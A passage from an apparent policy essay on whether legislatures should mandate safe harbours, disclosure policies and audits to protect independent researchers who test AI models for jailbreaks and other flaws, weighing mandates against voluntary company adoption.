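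Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want procurement rules to require audits, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. The auditors would be specialists with deep access to confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, and could find problems that no outsider would see. But they work by arrangement with the company, and an audit can go out of date within days as the product changes. Uninvited researchers keep testing between audits, on the service that the public uses.

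### Proposals for a statutory safe harbour

Congress could protect those researchers directly. The 2024 memo suggested using the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which included a safe harbour for research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues thought the safe harbour would probably not cover AI services and asked Congress to extend it. They drafted wording for the bug bounty but not for the safe harbour, so they left Congress to decide the hardest question, which was how the law would define good faith.

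In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later brief from Stanford University, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) recommended that companies adopt safe harbours voluntarily and that policymakers mandate them if companies did not. They cited the EU, which already requires protections for independent research on social media. Their proposed protection would cover any response that a company's terms prohibit but that is otherwise legal, so it would apply to harmful advice as well as security flaws.

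Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but narrower ones. These would protect good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors followed established best practice, and would avoid leaving a "liability gap". Such a gap could arise if a careless test damaged somebody else's system and the law shielded the tester from that person's claim as well as the developer's. A statute could avoid this by barring only claims by the company whose model the researcher tested.

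It is unclear whether any bill introduced since October 2026 takes up these proposals.

### Mandate or voluntary adoption

The best argument for a mandate is that a company's lawyers have little reason to volunteer a promise not to sue. The promise gives up a legal right and brings the company little measurable benefit. Klyman and colleagues reported in a 2024 memo that multiple companies had said they would not change their practices until the government compelled them. The memo doesn't name the companies, but their position is plausible.

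A law would also give researchers the same protection whichever company's model they test. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models currently has to read five sets of terms. Under a statute, she could read one set of rules instead, and she could rely on it in court even if a company later changed its policy. Only legislation could also reliably protect her from prosecution.

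Voluntary adoption has produced some results. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, and Anthropic opened its bounty for universal jailbreaks after the paper came out. Companies could make these changes quickly and revise them if they worked badly, but they also decided how far each change went.

Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and a compulsory disclosure policy carries the same risk. A developer could publish a faultless policy and answer every report with an automated message. The directive's requirement to report response times and unresolved cases would help, particularly if developers had to publish the figures.

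Cost matters more for small developers, but some parts of a disclosure policy cost much less than others. Checking hundreds of reports, most of them invalid, takes staff, while a promise not to sue good-faith researchers costs almost nothing. A legislature could therefore require the promise from every developer, and require response times and published statistics only from large ones. Applying a threshold like New York's to the whole policy would needlessly leave researchers who test smaller companies' models unprotected.

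Definitions are the hardest part of a statute to get right in advance. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered. When the chapter was published, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold. A statute that listed reportable jailbreaks or set fix times would probably become outdated just as quickly, and legislatures are slow to amend statutes.

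A law could instead impose duties that don't depend on how models work. It could require a contact address, a reply within days, a promise not to sue, and a date after which the researcher may publish without permission. It could define a reportable flaw as any output or action that the developer's usage policy prohibits, so that the definition would change with the policy. A developer might shorten its policy to narrow the definition, but it would then have to tell customers and regulators that it no longer prohibited, say, help with weapons. Severity scales and target times could stay in guidance, as they do under BOD 20-01.

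Legislators need to be more cautious about protecting researchers from account suspension, because a blanket exemption would also protect people who misuse the models. They could require developers to offer a prompt appeal and leave advance exemptions to vetting schemes that can adapt.

The Stanford brief did not specify how long policymakers should wait before deciding that voluntary adoption had failed. Well over a year after it appeared, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.
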